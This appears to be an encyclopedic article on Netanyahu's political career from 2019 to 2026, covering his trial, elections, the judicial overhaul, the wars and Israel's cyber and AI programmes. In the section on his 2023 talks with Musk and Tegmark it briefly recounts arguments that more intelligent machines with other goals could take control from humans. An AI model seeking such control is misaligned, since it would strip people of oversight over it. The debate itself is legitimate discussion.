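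In November 2025 Netanyahu asked President Isaac Herzog for a pardon without admitting guilt or offering to leave politics. He argued that the trial was dividing the country and taking time he needed to govern. Opponents replied that presidents normally pardon people after a conviction. Herzog was still considering the request in September 2026 and said his considerations were "solely substantive", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Netanyahu's pardon may shape coalition talks, election deadlock, Isaac Herzog hints*.

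In late November 2026 the judges recommended that prosecutors drop the bribery charge and reconsider Case 2000, according to i24NEWS's *Netanyahu’s lawyers accept Herzog’s offer to host talks on ending trial* (2026). They had already advised withdrawing the bribery charge in June, as The Yeshiva World's *Minister Calls on President Herzog to Pardon Netanyahu* reported. Dropping bribery, the gravest charge, would still leave Netanyahu accused of fraud and breach of trust. Herzog offered to host talks on ending the trial. By 29 November both the attorney general, Gali Baharav-Miara, and Netanyahu's lawyers had accepted, though the prosecution wanted a week's pause to study the judges' comments, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Benjamin Netanyahu trial*.

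### Five elections, 2019–2022

The charges made Netanyahu's leadership the main issue in Israeli politics. Several parties that agreed with him on most policies would no longer serve under him, and the bloc that still backed him won a majority only once after 2019.

| Election | Likud's seats | Seats of the parties ready to govern with Netanyahu | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 | 35 | 60 | No government |
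| September 2019 | 32 | 55 | No government |
| March 2020 | 36 | 58 | Rotation deal with Benny Gantz |
| March 2021 | 30 | 52 | Netanyahu lost office |
| November 2022 | 32 | 64 | Netanyahu returned |
| October 2026 | 27 | 53 | Eisenkot received the mandate |

In April 2019 Likud tied with Blue and White, a new centrist alliance under Benny Gantz, a former army chief. Lieberman refused to join Netanyahu's coalition without a law drafting more ultra-Orthodox men, which left Netanyahu one seat short of a majority. To keep the president from giving Gantz a turn, Netanyahu and his allies had the Knesset dissolve itself. After a second election in September, both men tried and failed to form a government.

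After the third election, 61 Knesset members recommended Gantz for prime minister, but a few of them would not support a government that relied on Arab-led parties. With the Covid pandemic under way, Gantz broke his promise never to serve under Netanyahu, which split his alliance. They agreed that Netanyahu would be prime minister for 18 months and Gantz would take over in November 2021. But if the Knesset passed no budget, it would dissolve automatically and Netanyahu would remain in office during the campaign. In December 2020 the two could not agree on a budget, and the Knesset dissolved. Gantz accused Netanyahu of planning this to avoid the handover, while Netanyahu blamed Gantz.

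The election of March 2021 left Netanyahu and his allies with 52 seats, or 59 with Bennett's new party. His side sought the support of Ra'am, an Islamist party of Arab citizens with 4 seats, but his far-right allies refused to depend on it. Lapid then formed a coalition of eight parties, including Ra'am, and let Bennett be prime minister first. On 13 June 2021 the Knesset approved their government by 60 votes to 59, ending Netanyahu's twelve consecutive years in office. The coalition lasted about 18 months and remains the only one that an Arab party has joined (Goldenberg, 2026, *Israel's election results are in. Here's what could happen next*).

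Netanyahu owed his return in November 2022 partly to the rule that a party needs 3.25% of the vote to enter the Knesset. He persuaded small far-right parties to run on one list, which won 14 seats. Among his opponents, the left-wing Meretz and the Arab party Balad ran alone, narrowly missed the threshold and won no seats. The two camps received almost the same number of votes, but Netanyahu's won 64 seats.

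Netanyahu took office on 29 December 2022 with ultra-Orthodox and far-right partners. Bezalel Smotrich, who wants to annex the West Bank, became finance minister. Itamar Ben-Gvir, whom a court had convicted in 2007 of inciting racism and supporting a terrorist organisation, took charge of the police. In earlier terms Netanyahu could have threatened to replace such partners with centrist parties. Now those parties refused to join him, so his partners could demand a great deal.

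### The judicial overhaul of 2023

On 4 January 2023 the justice minister, Yariv Levin, announced a plan to weaken the courts. It had several parts:

- The coalition would control the committee that appoints judges. It has nine members, and a Supreme Court appointment takes seven votes, so the three judges on it and the politicians can each block a candidate.
- Only a near-unanimous Supreme Court could strike down a law, and 61 Knesset members could then reinstate it.
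- Judges could no longer overturn government decisions for being extremely unreasonable.
- Ministries would no longer have to follow their legal advisers' opinions.

Supporters of the judicial overhaul argued that the Supreme Court had given itself the power to strike down laws. Israel has no full constitution, only a set of Basic Laws, and in 1995 the court ruled that two of them allowed it to overturn ordinary laws. Many of the Knesset members who passed those two had not expected this. Supporters also objected to judges having a veto over the choice of their successors, when elected politicians choose top judges in many democracies.

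Opponents answered that those democracies have other checks, such as a second chamber, a federal system or a constitution that is hard to amend. In Israel the coalition controls both the government and the single-chamber parliament, and the court is the main restraint on it. Opponents also pointed out that Netanyahu, who was on trial, would be gaining influence over the judges who might hear his appeal. He said the plan had nothing to do with his case.

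Some legal scholars outside the right also objected to the court's reach, but the proposed remedy went much further than their complaint justified, because a 61-vote override would have let almost any government set aside almost any ruling.

Hundreds of thousands of people protested week after week. Technology companies warned of lost investment, and reservists threatened to stop volunteering. In March Netanyahu dismissed his defence minister, Yoav Gallant, for urging a halt to the legislation. After a night of mass protests and a general strike, Netanyahu suspended it and later reinstated Gallant.

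In July the coalition passed one part, a ban on courts using the reasonableness standard, by 64 votes to none while the opposition boycotted. The Supreme Court struck it down on 1 January 2024 by eight votes to seven. In March 2025 the Knesset passed a milder change to the appointments committee, due to apply from the next Knesset. When that Knesset met, the first aims of Eisenkot's bloc included reversing such changes, according to KSL's *Eisenkot unveils agenda to reverse Netanyahu's policies*.

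### 7 October 2023 and the dispute over responsibility

On 7 October 2023 Hamas-led militants crossed from Gaza into southern Israel. They killed 1,200 people, mostly civilians, and abducted 251, according to ABC News' *What to know after Israel's election results* (2026). It was the deadliest day in Israel's history. Netanyahu, who was prime minister at the time, had always made security his main promise.

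Netanyahu says that the army and the intelligence services told him Hamas was deterred, and that nobody woke him that night with a warning. Three weeks into the war he blamed the security chiefs in a social media post, then deleted it and apologised. The heads of the army, military intelligence and the Shin Bet, Israel's internal security service, accepted some responsibility and left their posts.

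His critics accept that the intelligence failed but blame his policy as well. He had governed for all but 18 months of the previous 14 years and had let Qatar send cash to Gaza, which helped Hamas stay in power. They say he preferred a divided Palestinian leadership because it made a Palestinian state less likely. Netanyahu denies this and says the money was meant to prevent a humanitarian collapse. Military intelligence had also warned him in 2023 that Israel's enemies saw the turmoil over the courts as a weakness. The warning does not prove that the overhaul caused the attack, which Hamas had been preparing for much longer. It is harder for him to deny responsibility for the Gaza policy, because he set it, although the security chiefs also supported it.

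An independent inquiry might have settled some of this. Netanyahu resisted a state commission, whose members the Supreme Court president appoints, saying that half the country would not trust it. Opponents replied that he wanted to choose his own investigators.

### The Gaza war and the international courts

Days after the attack, Gantz and Eisenkot joined an emergency government. They left in June 2024, and Eisenkot accused Netanyahu of letting politics influence his decisions. Smotrich and Ben-Gvir had threatened to bring the government down if Netanyahu ended the war before destroying Hamas, and many hostages' families believed he was prolonging the war to keep his coalition together. Netanyahu said only military pressure would free the hostages. A ceasefire in January 2025 lasted two months. The next ceasefire, in October 2025, followed a plan by President Trump and brought home the last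 living hostages.

By the end of 2025, Gaza's health ministry, part of the Hamas-run administration, had counted more than 70,000 Palestinian deaths. Its count does not separate civilians from fighters. Israel says that it attacks military targets and that Hamas endangers civilians by fighting among them.

In November 2024 the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for Netanyahu and Gallant. Its judges found reasonable grounds to believe that the two were responsible for using starvation as a method of warfare, directing attacks on civilians, and for murder, persecution and other inhumane acts. Netanyahu's office called the accusations false and the decision antisemitic. Israel says it let large amounts of aid into Gaza. It also rejects the court's jurisdiction because it is not a member, while the judges base their jurisdiction on Palestine's membership. The court's more than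 120 member states have a duty to arrest Netanyahu, which limits where he can travel, though Hungary received him in 2025 without arresting him.

In December 2023 South Africa went to the International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, and accused Israel of committing genocide in Gaza. It cited the scale of killing, the obstruction of aid and statements by Israeli leaders. Israel replied that it was defending itself against Hamas, had no intent to destroy the Palestinians and had taken steps to protect civilians. In January 2024 the court ordered Israel to prevent genocidal acts and let in aid, but left the question of whether Israel had committed genocide for its final judgment.

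### War with Iran, 2025 and 2026

On 13 June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, missile forces and military leaders. Iran fired missiles at Israeli cities, the United States bombed three nuclear sites, and a ceasefire began after 12 days. Netanyahu, who had called for action against the nuclear programme for decades, declared a historic victory. Polls showed Likud gaining somewhat, but his coalition still short of a majority. On 28 February 2026 Israel and the United States went to war with Iran again, which suggests that the first victory was less complete than he had said.

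The wars gave Netanyahu little advantage over his main rival, Eisenkot. Eisenkot had supported the operations in Gaza, Lebanon and Iran, so voters who approved of them could still vote against Netanyahu.

### The election of 27 October 2026 and the coalition talks

Turnout was nearly 78%, the highest since 1999. Likud remained the largest party with 27 seats, but Netanyahu's bloc won only 53, down from a peak of 68 in the previous Knesset. Eisenkot's centre-right Yashar party and its partners won 48, and Arab-led parties won a record 19.

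Scheer (2026) noted in *Israel's parliament sworn in as Eisenkot tries to forge a government* that the bloc still did better than expected. The electoral threshold, which had helped Netanyahu in 2022, hurt him this time because small right-wing parties fell below it, wasting votes that would have supported him. Likud claimed that Arab-led parties had stolen the election but offered no evidence.

Eisenkot received the mandate on 8 November. Two days later his bloc introduced bills for an official inquiry into the 7 October attack and for term limits on prime ministers. It then won the new Knesset's first vote by 63 to 50, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Eisenkot's bloc wins first Knesset vote, paving way to shape legislation*. Netanyahu's opponents could therefore legislate while he was still caretaker prime minister, although they had difficulty agreeing on a government.

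Netanyahu tried to divide his opponents. He called any partnership with Arab-led parties a betrayal and proposed a unity government of Jewish-led parties, which Eisenkot considered insincere. He also pressed for new strikes on Iran, which many Israelis saw as an attempt to use an emergency to stay in power. On 4 December he agreed to a state commission of inquiry, according to the IsraelInfo headline *Айзенкот встретился с Герцогом, Нетаниягу согласен на государственную комиссию по расследованию*. He had long resisted such a commission, and the timing suggests that his agreement was an offer to wavering opponents.

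Bennett wavered most, saying he would vote against a government that relied on Arab lawmakers, although he had governed with Ra'am in 2021. The six other members of his faction defied him and sided with Eisenkot, who was left with 47 seats. Eisenkot also negotiated with United Torah Judaism, an ultra-Orthodox party with 7 seats, but the two sides disagreed over drafting men who study in religious seminaries.

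On the afternoon of 6 December, hours before his 28 days ran out, Eisenkot was still considering asking for two more weeks. His aides were nervous about the vote count, according to NEWSru.co.il's *СМИ* (2026). With Ra'am's support he would have 55 votes against a combined 54 for Netanyahu's bloc and Bennett, so a single rebel could defeat him. The Joint List, an alliance of other Arab-led parties, had indicated that some of its members would vote for him if necessary.

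Shortly before midnight, Eisenkot announced an emergency government instead and said he would keep negotiating to broaden it, according to Naharnet's *Israel's Eisenkot says he has formed a new government for parliament approval* (2026). Netanyahu replied, "We don't resign, we fight."

Netanyahu lost his majority in the sixth election since 2019, but on 7 December 2026 he was still caretaker prime minister. The Knesset had about a week left to vote on Eisenkot's minority government. If Eisenkot lost the vote, Herzog could ask Netanyahu to try to form a government next. If Netanyahu also failed, a seventh election could follow early in 2027.

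## Promoting Israel as a cyber power and then an AI power, 2010–2026

### The cyber institutions, 2010–2018

In 2010 security researchers discovered Stuxnet, a computer worm that had damaged uranium centrifuges in Iran. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel. It showed that software could wreck machinery, and Israel's power and water systems were vulnerable to the same kind of attack. That November Netanyahu asked Isaac Ben-Israel, a retired general who had run the Defence Ministry's weapons research, to lead a task force on cyber policy. Ben-Israel gathered about 80 experts from the army, universities, industry and ministries. Their goal was to make Israel one of the world's five leading cyber powers by 2015.

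The government adopted their main proposals in August 2011 and created the National Cyber Bureau in the Prime Minister's Office. Under its first head, Eviatar Matania, the Bureau advised Netanyahu, coordinated the ministries and paid for research, but it did not defend networks itself. The Shin Bet had supervised the protection of critical systems such as electricity since 2002 and wanted to cover more of the civilian economy. In 2014 Netanyahu gave that wider role to a new civilian authority instead, because companies might hesitate to open their computers to a secret service. At the end of 2017 the government merged this authority with the Bureau to form the National Cyber Directorate, which handles policy and civilian cyber defence.

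In January 2014 Netanyahu announced a cyber park in Beersheba, a poor city in the southern desert. The plan was to put Ben-Gurion University, foreign companies, start-ups, the national team that responds to cyberattacks and the army's technology units within walking distance of each other. Several multinationals opened offices there, but the army's move south fell years behind schedule and most of the industry stayed around Tel Aviv.

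Beersheba showed on a small scale how the whole policy was meant to work. Conscription lets the army test each year's school leavers and send the best to units such as Unit 8200, which intercepts communications. These recruits work on hard security problems at 19 or 20 and leave a few years later with skills, contacts and often an idea for a company. State grants pay for research too risky for private investors. The Bureau also helped to fund cyber research centres at the main universities, which train people the army did not pick as well. Foreign investors supply larger sums, and foreign companies buy the successful start-ups or open laboratories in Israel. Some founders then invest in the next group of veterans.

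Netanyahu promoted Israel as a cyber power at the annual cyber conferences in Tel Aviv. He would describe how hackers could bring down airliners or paralyse a country, then tell the audience that cybersecurity was an excellent business because no defence works for long and customers have to keep buying new ones. He still likes to recall the top-five forecast. "People did not quite buy it," he said in August 2026, according to Israel National News.

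### How much credit he deserves

The industry grew quickly. By the cyber authorities' own figures, exports rose from about $6 billion in 2014 to $11 billion in 2021. Israeli cyber companies raised $8.8 billion in 2021, around 40% of private investment in the field worldwide, but that was an exceptional year, when capital was easy to raise everywhere. The venture capital firm YL Ventures counted only about $1.9 billion in funding in 2023 and $4 billion in 2024. In 2025 Google agreed to pay $32 billion for Wiz, a cloud security company whose Israeli founders had served in military intelligence.

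Much of what made this possible predated Netanyahu's policy. Check Point, which sold one of the first commercial firewalls, was founded in 1993, and one of its founders came from Unit 8200. That same year, Rabin's government started Yozma, a state fund that attracted foreign venture capital to Israel. The Jerusalem Post concluded in June 2026 that private companies had driven much of the cyber success and that the government had followed them.

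Netanyahu's own contribution was probably in organisation and salesmanship. He saw early that civilian networks needed a defender, gave cyber security a place in his office and settled the dispute with the Shin Bet. He also promoted Israeli companies to as many foreign leaders as he could. This helped the industry, but it already had founders, investors and a training system, and would probably have grown a good deal without him.

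### Spyware exports

Some Israeli companies sell tools for cyberattacks. The best known is NSO Group, whose Pegasus spyware can take over a phone, sometimes without the owner touching anything, to read messages and switch on the microphone. In July 2021 a group of 17 news organisations, working with Amnesty International, reported that NSO's government customers had used it against journalists, activists and opposition politicians. The United States put NSO on a trade blacklist that November.

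NSO needs a licence from Israel's Defence Ministry for each export, so the government shares responsibility for who gets its Pegasus spyware. In January 2022 The New York Times reported that Netanyahu's governments had used these licences to win diplomatic support, including from Gulf states. The paper also reported that he had stepped in when Saudi Arabia's licence lapsed in 2020. Netanyahu's spokesman denied that he had offered spyware to foreign leaders in return for political favours, and said that the Defence Ministry supervised all sales.

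The government generally replies that it licenses such tools only for sale to states, and only for use against terrorism and serious crime. Police forces have used Pegasus against both. But the ministry can't easily monitor how customers use the tools after the sale, and several customers were governments that treat critics as criminals. Late in 2021, when Bennett was prime minister, the ministry reportedly cut the list of countries that could buy cyber tools from 102 to 37, which suggests the earlier controls had been too loose.

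### The industry turns against him

Technology companies had been the showpiece of Netanyahu's economic policy, and in January 2023 their employees were among the first to strike against his judicial overhaul. They argued that investors need courts that a government can't control. Papaya Global, a payroll company, said it would move its money out of Israel, and Wiz said it would not bring in $300 million it had raised abroad. These threats were serious because technology accounts for more than half of the country's exports (Prosor, *Israel's first AI prime minister*, 2026). Netanyahu replied that the changes would help business by reducing litigation and that the alarm was political.

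Funding for Israeli technology companies roughly halved, from about $15 billion in 2022 to about $7 billion in 2023. Venture capital worldwide fell by only about 38%, so something specific to Israel was probably deterring investors. More founders also registered their new companies in the United States. It is impossible to tell from the data how much the judicial overhaul contributed to these changes, since funding had been falling since early 2022 as interest rates rose, and the war with Hamas disrupted the last quarter of 2023. Investment recovered in 2024 and 2025, even though the coalition revived the overhaul and passed part of it in March 2025, so the damage was smaller or shorter than the protesters had feared.

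### The conversations of September 2023

On 18 September 2023 Netanyahu met Elon Musk at Tesla in California for an interview. According to JTA, local Israeli technology workers were leading protests against the overhaul. Musk told Netanyahu that Tesla's staff had objected to the interview more than to anything else he had done. Netanyahu defended the overhaul but called the original plan to let a simple Knesset majority override the court a mistake.

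Rev's *Elon Musk and Benjamin Netanyahu Talk AI and Anti-Semitism* gives the full transcript of the talk, which was mostly about artificial intelligence. Netanyahu compared humanity to the Israelites outside the promised land, whom Moses told to choose between a blessing and a curse. He said the blessings of AI included longer lives, robots to care for the old and an end to scarcity. The curse could be manipulated minds, damaged democracies, crime, wars that run out of control and, finally, machines that control humans. He was most worried about the speed of change, saying that people had centuries to adapt to farming and perhaps a century to adapt to industry, but might have only a few years to adapt to AI.

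He also had a scheme for controlling it, in three tiers:

- Like-minded countries would agree on a code of conduct, which he thought fairly easy.
- The major powers would restrain each other through fear, as they do with nuclear weapons. Without some understanding between them, he expected "mutually assured chaos".
- Somebody would have to police rogue states, criminals and runaway companies. He considered this the hardest part.

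Musk answered that advanced AI needs data centres so large that their heat is visible from space. Netanyahu, who had spent years tracking Iran's enrichment plants, found this encouraging because governments can regulate a small number of visible sites. The argument applies to training the most powerful systems, but regulating those sites offers less protection once somebody has copied a finished model, because it can run on far fewer machines.

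Netanyahu admitted that he had no model to follow for AI, where there was "really no one to look at". He said that as finance minister he could copy countries with successful market economies, and that Israel had worked out its cyber policy as it went along.

Two more guests then joined them: Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who had organised an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. In this second conversation, which Rev's *AI Safety Panel* transcribes, Netanyahu asked Brockman whether he really believed AI would create more jobs than it destroyed. Brockman said it was far from obvious. Netanyahu said that if it destroyed more, the state would have to guarantee a decent living to people who could not find work, which he called a challenge for "a free market guy".

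He was equally uneasy about monopolies. AI was producing trillion-dollar companies almost overnight, he said, and concentrating wealth and power in fewer hands. He also worried about countries without the computers, data or talent to compete. Israeli inventions such as drip irrigation had benefited everyone, he said, but AI might widen the gap between rich and poor countries and make the world less stable.

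Tegmark argued that humans could lose control to far more intelligent machines that did not share their goals, and that humans might then go extinct. Netanyahu pressed him to explain how, and restated the argument correctly. His own view was less clear. He said he was on the side of the human species, but also that the problem was "not really extinction", and he spent longer discussing what people would live for if they no longer had to struggle. He hoped there were about six years before the larger question arose.

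He rejected Tegmark's proposed pause. "We ain't going to get it," he said, and the only option was to "accelerate our own efforts" while like-minded countries agreed on standards. Many people who fear AI hold this position because they think a country that stops alone will fall behind. But if every country reasons this way, they all get less of the time that Netanyahu had just said was running out. He also said he wanted Israel among the top three countries in AI and promised a national policy within a few months.

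Four days later he raised the same themes at the United Nations General Assembly. He repeated the comparison with the farming and industrial revolutions, listed the dangers, including machines that might one day control people, and urged the leading nations to work together quickly to address them. He did not propose a specific treaty or institution.

Reactions to the California meeting differed. Daniel (2023), in *Benjamin Netanyahu fears AI could ‘cannibalize’ more jobs than it creates*, called Netanyahu a "remarkably level-headed critic" of AI. Globes' *Netanyahu meets Musk was pure public relations* noted that the two men never discussed investment in Israel, one of Netanyahu's stated reasons for going. Both men needed good publicity, Netanyahu because of the overhaul and Musk because of antisemitism on his social network, X. But Netanyahu had read Tegmark's book and asked better questions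 than a publicity event required, though his later actions are a better test of how seriously he took the answers.

### Four plans for AI

Hamas attacked Israel less than three weeks later, and the promised policy took almost three years. The war explains only part of the delay, because Netanyahu had first ordered an AI plan in 2018. Globes' *Israel AI Directorate unveils modest national plan* describes the 2026 programme as the fourth such plan.

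| Plan | Money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ben-Israel and Matania, ordered in 2018 | NIS 10 billion proposed | The government never discussed it |
| Orna Berry's committee, 2020 | NIS 5 billion proposed | Governments approved about NIS 1 billion in two phases |
| Jacob Nagel's committee, 2025 | NIS 25 billion over five years proposed | The government created the National AI Directorate |
| National AI Directorate, 2026 | NIS 3 billion budget for 2026 | Netanyahu launched it in August, with most projects still at an early stage |

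For the first AI plan, Netanyahu's office turned to the two men who had shaped his cyber policy and again aimed for a top-five ranking. This time hundreds of volunteer experts worked for about two years before elections and changes of government intervened. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an audit of the whole effort, the State Comptroller of Israel blamed the National Security Council for never bringing the result to the cabinet.

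The audit also criticised what followed. Of the NIS 550 million approved for 2021–23, officials had committed only 40%, and only 11% of the part for powerful computers. The Defence Ministry signed the contract for a Hebrew and Arabic language model on the last day of the period. Bennett and Lapid governed for part of this time, so Netanyahu is not solely to blame. But after he returned to office, the Innovation Ministry let its predecessor's national programme lapse. No single body was in charge, and six years after his first order Israel still had no long-term AI strategy.

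In September 2023, Netanyahu told his cabinet that AI was far more powerful than cyber and that Israel should aim for third place in the world. The next serious attempt to reach that goal came in 2025, when a committee led by Nagel, a close associate of his, proposed a supercomputer with 60,000 graphics processors, the chips that train AI models, at a cost of NIS 18 billion. Calcalist's *Nagel Committee submits AI report to Netanyahu* compared the report to a wish list, and critics complained that it had no cost-benefit analysis. *Recommendations of the Nagel Committee*, published by the Israeli security institute INSS, raised the concern that the committee had chosen expensive status symbols over steps that would help.

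The government approved the National AI Directorate that September. In October Netanyahu's office appointed Erez Askal to run it. Askal was a retired brigadier general who had commanded the army's satellite and mapping intelligence unit, and Calcalist noted that he got the job without a tender. The cabinet approved a full national programme in June 2026, and Netanyahu launched it on 9 August. He said Israel would become a global AI superpower, "just as we did with cyber".

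### What the programme has delivered

The June decision set a goal of 100,000 processors for use in Israel. It also promised a national quantum computer, an AI institute, worker training, better public services and a special effort on AI for cybersecurity and robotics, according to Israel National News.

Israel has a small fraction of that computing power. In January 2026 the Israel Innovation Authority's *Access to National Supercomputer is Open, Offering Discounted Nvidia B200 GPUs Accelerators* (2026) invited companies and researchers to apply for 1,000 processors, which the authority will allocate over several years. Globes put the machine's total capacity at about 4,000 processors and calculated that 100,000 of Nvidia's newest would cost $13.5 billion, many times the directorate's annual budget. Officials seemed willing to settle for buying 3,000 to 6,000 more and encouraging private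 companies to buy the rest.

In the summer of 2026 the electricity regulator stopped approving grid connections for data centres for four months while it reconsidered its rules, which froze dozens of projects. The government was planning to put its own supercomputer abroad, where it could build faster, even though the supercomputer was part of a programme meant to make Israel technologically independent.

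The other results were modest when the directorate presented its plan in August, and an industry source called the whole plan "a drop in the ocean". The directorate wanted to bring 100 scientists back to Israel, and three had agreed to come. Pupils in two grades would get 30 hours of AI lessons a year. The directorate had not decided who would build an Israeli language model. It had invited bids for a quantum computer without giving a budget, although the Innovation Authority already had its own project.

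The directorate had existed for less than a year, so it is early to call it a failure, but the comparison with cyber may have misled Netanyahu. A cyber start-up needs a few clever people and some laptops, which Israel had. Large AI models need land, electricity and enormous amounts of capital, which Israel lacks, and its governments have been slow to make the necessary state investment. Askal seems to recognise this, since he stresses practical uses of AI in medicine, farming and defence more than competing with the largest models.

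### Second in cyber, third in AI

On 23 September 2026, five weeks before the election, Netanyahu said that Israel would become the world's third AI power within five years, behind the United States and China. He said this in a video with Oren Dobronsky, an entrepreneur and television personality whom Likud had just added to its candidate list. The goal was three years old, but the deadline seems to have been new. Global Times' *内塔尼亚胡：5年内，追上中美* (2026), a report in a Chinese state newspaper, also reports that he said Israel had already become the world's second cyber power.

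At the August launch he had made a narrower claim, that Israel was second only to the United States "in investments in cyber ventures". The funding figures make that believable. Being the second cyber power is a much larger claim, because it also covers espionage, attack and the defence of a country's own networks. In 2021 the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a British research institute, put the United States alone in its top tier and Israel in the second, with China, Russia, Britain, France, Canada and Australia. Harvard's Belfer Center left Israel out of its top ten in 2022. Such rankings miss a lot because Israel keeps its best capabilities secret. It may well deserve a place in the top five, but there is no good public evidence that it ranks above China or Russia.

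Israel has further to go in AI than in cyber. Israel's State Comptroller reported that the country fell from 5th to 9th between 2019 and 2024 in the Tortoise index, which compares countries' AI investment, innovation and use. It did well on talent and research but ranked 26th for infrastructure and 32nd for government strategy. To come third, Israel would have to overtake six countries, most of them with larger economies.

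### What became of the warnings

Little in the programme deals with the dangers that Netanyahu described in 2023. The June decision responds to his worries about manipulation and jobs by calling for defences against deepfakes and for a body to plan for changes in the labour market. None of its eight main provisions covers testing powerful models, the concentration of power in a few companies or the loss of human control. They also omit the international code of conduct that he had called fairly easy.

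He had also changed his emphasis, from treating AI in 2023 as a threat that countries must manage together to presenting it in 2026 mainly as a race. At the launch in August 2026 he again said that time was short, but the danger he described was that Israel would be "left behind". The war, the arrival of useful AI products and the optimism expected at a launch may explain some of the change.

Regulation is part of the directorate's job. In 2024 the comptroller found that the government had not approved even the general principles two ministries had drafted. Askal wants rules that bring order without stifling innovation, but his main worry is dependence on foreign companies. In November 2026 he warned that countries without a plan could lose much of their sovereignty within five to seven years, as foreign AI came to run their electricity, water and hospitals, according to The Jerusalem Post's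 *Israel faces sovereignty threat from foreign AI control, AI chief warns*. He wants Israel to work with foreign companies but keep control of the AI in its essential services.
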